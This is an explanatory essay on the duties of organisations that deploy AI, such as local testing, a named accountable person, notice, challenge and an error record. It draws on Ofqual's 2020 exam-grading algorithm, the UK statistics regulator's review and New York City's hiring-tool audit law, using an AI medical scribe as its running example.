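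Suppose the scribe gets a dose wrong in 0.1% of consultations when patients speak their first language, and in 2% when they don't. If 5% of the consultations in the developer's test are in a second language, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 1 note in 500. At a hospital where 30% are in a second language, it is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 1 in 150. The hospital's error rate is more than three times the developer's, even if the developer reported its test result accurately.

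The consequences of errors differ too. A misheard number in a physiotherapy note may mean a few extra knee bends, but on a children's cancer ward it could be fatal. American forensic laboratories deal with this problem by splitting the work of validation. The makers of the DNA software that Jin and colleagues studied validate it first, and each laboratory then validates it again. The laboratories did their part badly, but the same division makes sense for hospitals.

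An organisation that deploys AI owes people at least five things that a developer can't supply:

1. A test of the system in the place where it will work.
2. A named person who answers for it and has the power to switch it off.
3. A notice that people can understand.
4. A way to challenge a result, early enough to make a difference.
5. A record of errors, corrections and what changed because of them.

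Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had some version of most of these in the summer of 2020. Its grading system still collapsed within four days.

### How an algorithm graded England's pupils

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual (2020) had advised holding them with pupils spaced apart. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told it to produce calculated grades and to avoid excessive grade inflation.

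Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the algorithm then used a school's past results in a subject to predict how many of each grade the school would get, adjusting for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

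In a history class of 20 at a school whose record predicted two As, the pupil whom the teacher ranked third would get a B, even if the teacher had given her an A. Teachers' grades did not count in classes that size. In groups of about five or fewer, the teachers' grades stood, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for so few people. For groups of between five and 15, the algorithm combined the teachers' grades with the statistical prediction.

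Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the grades. Teachers had mostly predicted how pupils would do on a good day, and some schools were more generous than others. The teachers' A-level grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the outcome for 718,276 A-level grades:

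| Change from the teacher's grade | Share of A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Lowered by three or more grades | 0.2% |
| Lowered by two grades | 3.3% |
| Lowered by one grade | 35.6% |
| Unchanged | 58.7% |
| Raised | 2.2% |

The algorithm therefore lowered 39.1% of the grades, or about 281,000. Students in subjects with small classes did much better. In Latin, where 72% of schools had very small groups, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points higher in mathematics. This helped private schools, which often teach in small classes, although Ofqual maintains that they would have gained even more if it had left all the teachers' grades unchanged.

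### Why publishing the method did not help

Ofqual had told the public a fair amount beforehand. It consulted on its aims for the adjustment, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. On 21 July it published an explanation of how it was producing results and presented it to about 150 people. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) warned schools that a substantial number of pupils would have at least one adjusted grade.

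Ofqual did not publish the complete method. The House of Commons Education Committee had asked for the model on 11 July, after warning that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. In a letter to the committee's chair on 6 August, Ofqual (2020) said that publication before results day might reveal results early or mislead pupils into thinking they knew theirs. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the method, but it doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to a wide panel of outside statisticians.

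Ofqual also gave people an accurate figure that was easy to misread. Four days before the A-level results, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in a newspaper article, *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year*, that he expected the vast majority of grades to be within one grade of the teacher's. The final figure was 96.4%. But that figure would include both a pupil who kept an A and one who dropped to a B and lost a university place.

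The full method came out in a 319-page report on results day, 13 August, when universities were already deciding who had a place. The report contained a great deal about whether the grades were right on average, but a pupil who wanted to know whether their own grade was right could not find out from it.

Pupils also had no way to affect the result. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would miss it in an exam they had sat, whereas in 2020 the algorithm and the teachers' rankings decided which 200 would miss it. Taylor called it a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept this.

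Taylor may well be right, but the explanation somewhat understates Ofqual's responsibility, because Ofqual knew before results day that some grades would be badly wrong. It estimated that about 0.2% of grades belonged to bright pupils at schools with poor past results, whom the algorithm would mark down because of their predecessors' performance. Ofqual left these grades to the appeals process because it could not tell in advance which ones needed changing. If the same share applied to A levels, that would be about 1,400 grades. At 20 minutes each, ten people could have reviewed them in under two weeks, calling schools where necessary. They would not have got every case right, but they could have spared some pupils the shock of a badly wrong grade.

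MPs and Ofqual also disagreed about bias. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, cited government figures showing that the algorithm had cut grades at C and above by 10.4% for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.3% for better-off ones. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows the reverse pattern at A and A*. Ofqual replied that the gaps in final results had not widened since earlier years. Both sides can be right if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils in the middle of the range, though group averages do little to reassure a pupil who has just lost a place.

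Against Ofqual's advice, Williamson announced that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for these appeals, which it had agreed with the Department for Education. Williamson telephoned that evening to say that the rules were not government policy, and Ofqual's board withdrew them that night. On Monday, Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and announced that every pupil would receive the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. The change also applied to GCSE results, due later that week.

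Pupils welcomed the reversal, but it was not obviously fairer. It restored the advantage of having an optimistic teacher, and pupils with cautious teachers could only remedy that by sitting an exam in the autumn.

### Trustworthiness, quality and value

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK, at first stayed out of the dispute, stating in August 2020 that public bodies' operational use of models was outside its role. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it to investigate anyway. The resulting review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (OSR, 2021), covered all four UK nations, which had used similar methods and all gone back to the teachers' grades.

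The OSR judged the models by the three principles of its Code of Practice for Statistics. A hospital could apply the same principles to an AI scribe.

| Principle | What it covers | What the review found | What a hospital could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | How openly and honestly the organisation works | Staff acted with integrity but did not fully explain the models' limits | Have we told doctors and patients what the scribe gets wrong? |
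| Quality | Data, methods and checks | Regulators checked totals thoroughly but reviewed few individual results | Have we read the notes of the patients it is likeliest to fail? |
| Value | Whether the model serves the public good | Regulators tested how people felt about the process, and not about its effect on individuals | What do patients gain from the time that doctors save? |

The finding on quality is probably the most useful to a deployer. Newspapers were bound to find pupils whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions, and the OSR thought the regulators should have looked at such cases first. A hospital could do the same by reading the 20 notes that doctors corrected most heavily.

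O'Neill might object to the review's title, since an organisation can win public confidence without deserving it. Ofqual had plenty of support in its consultation, when nobody knew who would lose, and the grades that finally satisfied people were less consistent than the ones they rejected. Most of the review's detailed lessons avoid this mistake by focusing on what a model's builders should do, such as inviting technical criticism, stating the model's limits and making the grounds for appeal clear.

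The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics* dates the release of the Code's current edition, 3.0, to 30 October 2025. The new edition keeps the three principles and, according to the regulator's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, builds in "intelligent transparency". Spiegelhalter's guest post from March 2026, *Don't ask for trust in statistics, earn it*, connects the Code with O'Neill and draws on her influence to argue that statistical communication should centre on trustworthiness instead of trust. The principle of value adds something to her list of honesty, competence and reliability, since an organisation can have all three and still build a tool that nobody needs.

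### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to turn some of a deployer's duties into law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

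For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether more than 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets any of these conditions. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The company can say that the recruiter makes the decision, although the recruiter never saw the other 950. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have no tool. Wright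 and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs, which would be a success for the law, or decided that they didn't have to publish. Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some years of data, provided it discloses this.

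The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is little evidence of how well the tools were working. Applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain, and when the auditors rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls were misdirected.

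One fairly easy fix would be for the city to require every large employer to publish a signed statement, even if it only said "We use no automated screening" or "Our tool is exempt because a recruiter reads every application." Anyone could then spot an employer that broke the rule by publishing nothing, and a former recruiter could show that a statement was false.

### The five duties in one hospital

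Suppose the medical director has bought the scribe. Each duty could turn into paperwork within a year, so it helps to know in advance what that would look like.

| Duty | Evidence that the hospital met it | Sign of box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | Results from its own clinics and a list of uses it ruled out | The "local" figures match the supplier's brochure |
| Named person | A dated decision to restrict or pause the scribe, with reasons | The named person has never opened the error log |
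| Notice | In a spot check, most patients can say what the program does and how to refuse it | Every patient has ticked the box and few can describe the scribe |
| Challenge | Dates showing how quickly staff corrected notes and told anyone who had a copy | The hospital counts the complaints it has closed and not the notes it has corrected |
| Record | Errors that led to a change in the software, the training or the rules | An empty log, or a full one that has changed nothing |

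The local test should focus on the patients the scribe is most likely to fail. If it gets a dose wrong in 2% of second-language consultations, a random sample of 200 consultations would include about 60 second-language ones, and there would be a 30% chance that none of those 60 contained an error (0.98⁶⁰). Testing 150 second-language consultations reduces that chance to 5%. If comparing each note with its recording takes ten minutes, this takes 25 hours. If the test finds errors, the hospital can avoid using the scribe in those consultations until the supplier has fixed it.

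The named person should be the director who commissions the scribe, not just the doctor who signs the note. A doctor can correct one dose but can't renegotiate the contract or withdraw the scribe from a ward, and a hospital that blames the doctor every time will never find out that the drafts are getting worse. After the exam grades collapsed, Taylor wrote that the blame lay "with us collectively", which may be fair but doesn't tell a pupil whom to contact. The OSR recommended stating clearly who commissions a model and who develops it, so the software firm should have a named person too.

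Notice is the easiest duty to fake, because people can sign a long consent form without understanding it. The director could ask 20 patients, as they leave, what happens to the recording. If only four know, the hospital should rewrite the notice, even if all 20 signed it.

Challenging what an AI system produces is harder than it sounds. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability requires discussion and a possible sanction as well as a right to information. A complaints form only lets people ask. A patient might tell the doctor "I don't drink every day" and find three months later that the note says "drinks every day". By then, an insurer has seen the note, the doctor has forgotten the conversation, and the hospital has deleted the recording after 30 days, as it promised.

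Deleting recordings protects privacy, but it also removes evidence patients may need to prove a mistake. The hospital could send every patient the note within a week, and keep the recording beyond 30 days only if the patient disputes the note. If the note is wrong, the hospital should correct it and tell the insurer. If the hospital refuses, the patient needs someone outside it, such as a regulator or an ombudsman, who can overrule it. Speed matters as much as the right to appeal. Pupils in 2020 could appeal through their schools, but a successful appeal in October was little use to someone who had lost a university place in August.

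A council that uses AI to sort housing applications owes people more at this stage, because its system affects a decision and not just a record. A tenant who has dropped down the list needs to know the main reasons why and to speak to an official who can move them back up.

The record of errors should include more than complaints. Suppose 100 signed notes contain a mistake. If 30 of those patients read their notes, 10 of the 30 notice the mistake and half of the 10 report it, the hospital hears about only 5 of the 100. Five entries in a log would look reassuring, so staff have to look for the other errors themselves. Kun's model of accountability also ends with an update to the AI, because the purpose is to improve future conduct. If the log shows "fifteen" turning into "fifty" every month, the hospital isn't learning from its errors.

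### What a small practice can manage

Rules like these tend to favour large organisations, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose the testing and paperwork cost $20,000 a year. A hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year would pay 20 cents a note, while a two-doctor practice that writes 10,000 would pay $2. The practice might give up a useful tool, or copy the hospital's documents under its own name.

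An organisation's duties should depend on how badly its use of AI could hurt people, though the amount of paperwork can depend on its size. Small organisations shouldn't be exempt, because a wrong dose does the same harm in a village surgery as in a large hospital. A small landlord who lets a program reject tenants has as much power over each applicant as a large one.

Practices could share the testing, which takes the most time. If 25 of them pooled a test of 300 recordings, each would have to compare 12 recordings with the notes, which takes two hours. They could also jointly insist on a contract that requires the supplier to tell all of them when one practice finds a fault. A shared test would miss problems specific to one practice, such as a doctor who mumbles, so each should still check a few of its own notes when it starts using the system.

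The other duties take a small practice very little effort. Everyone there already knows which doctor is in charge, and that doctor can explain the scribe in a minute, correct a note while the patient watches and keep the log in a notebook. In some ways the practice is better placed than the hospital, where a complaint may pass through three departments before it reaches anyone who can act on it. A practice that can't manage these duties could use the scribe only for letters that contain no doses, or continue to type everything itself.
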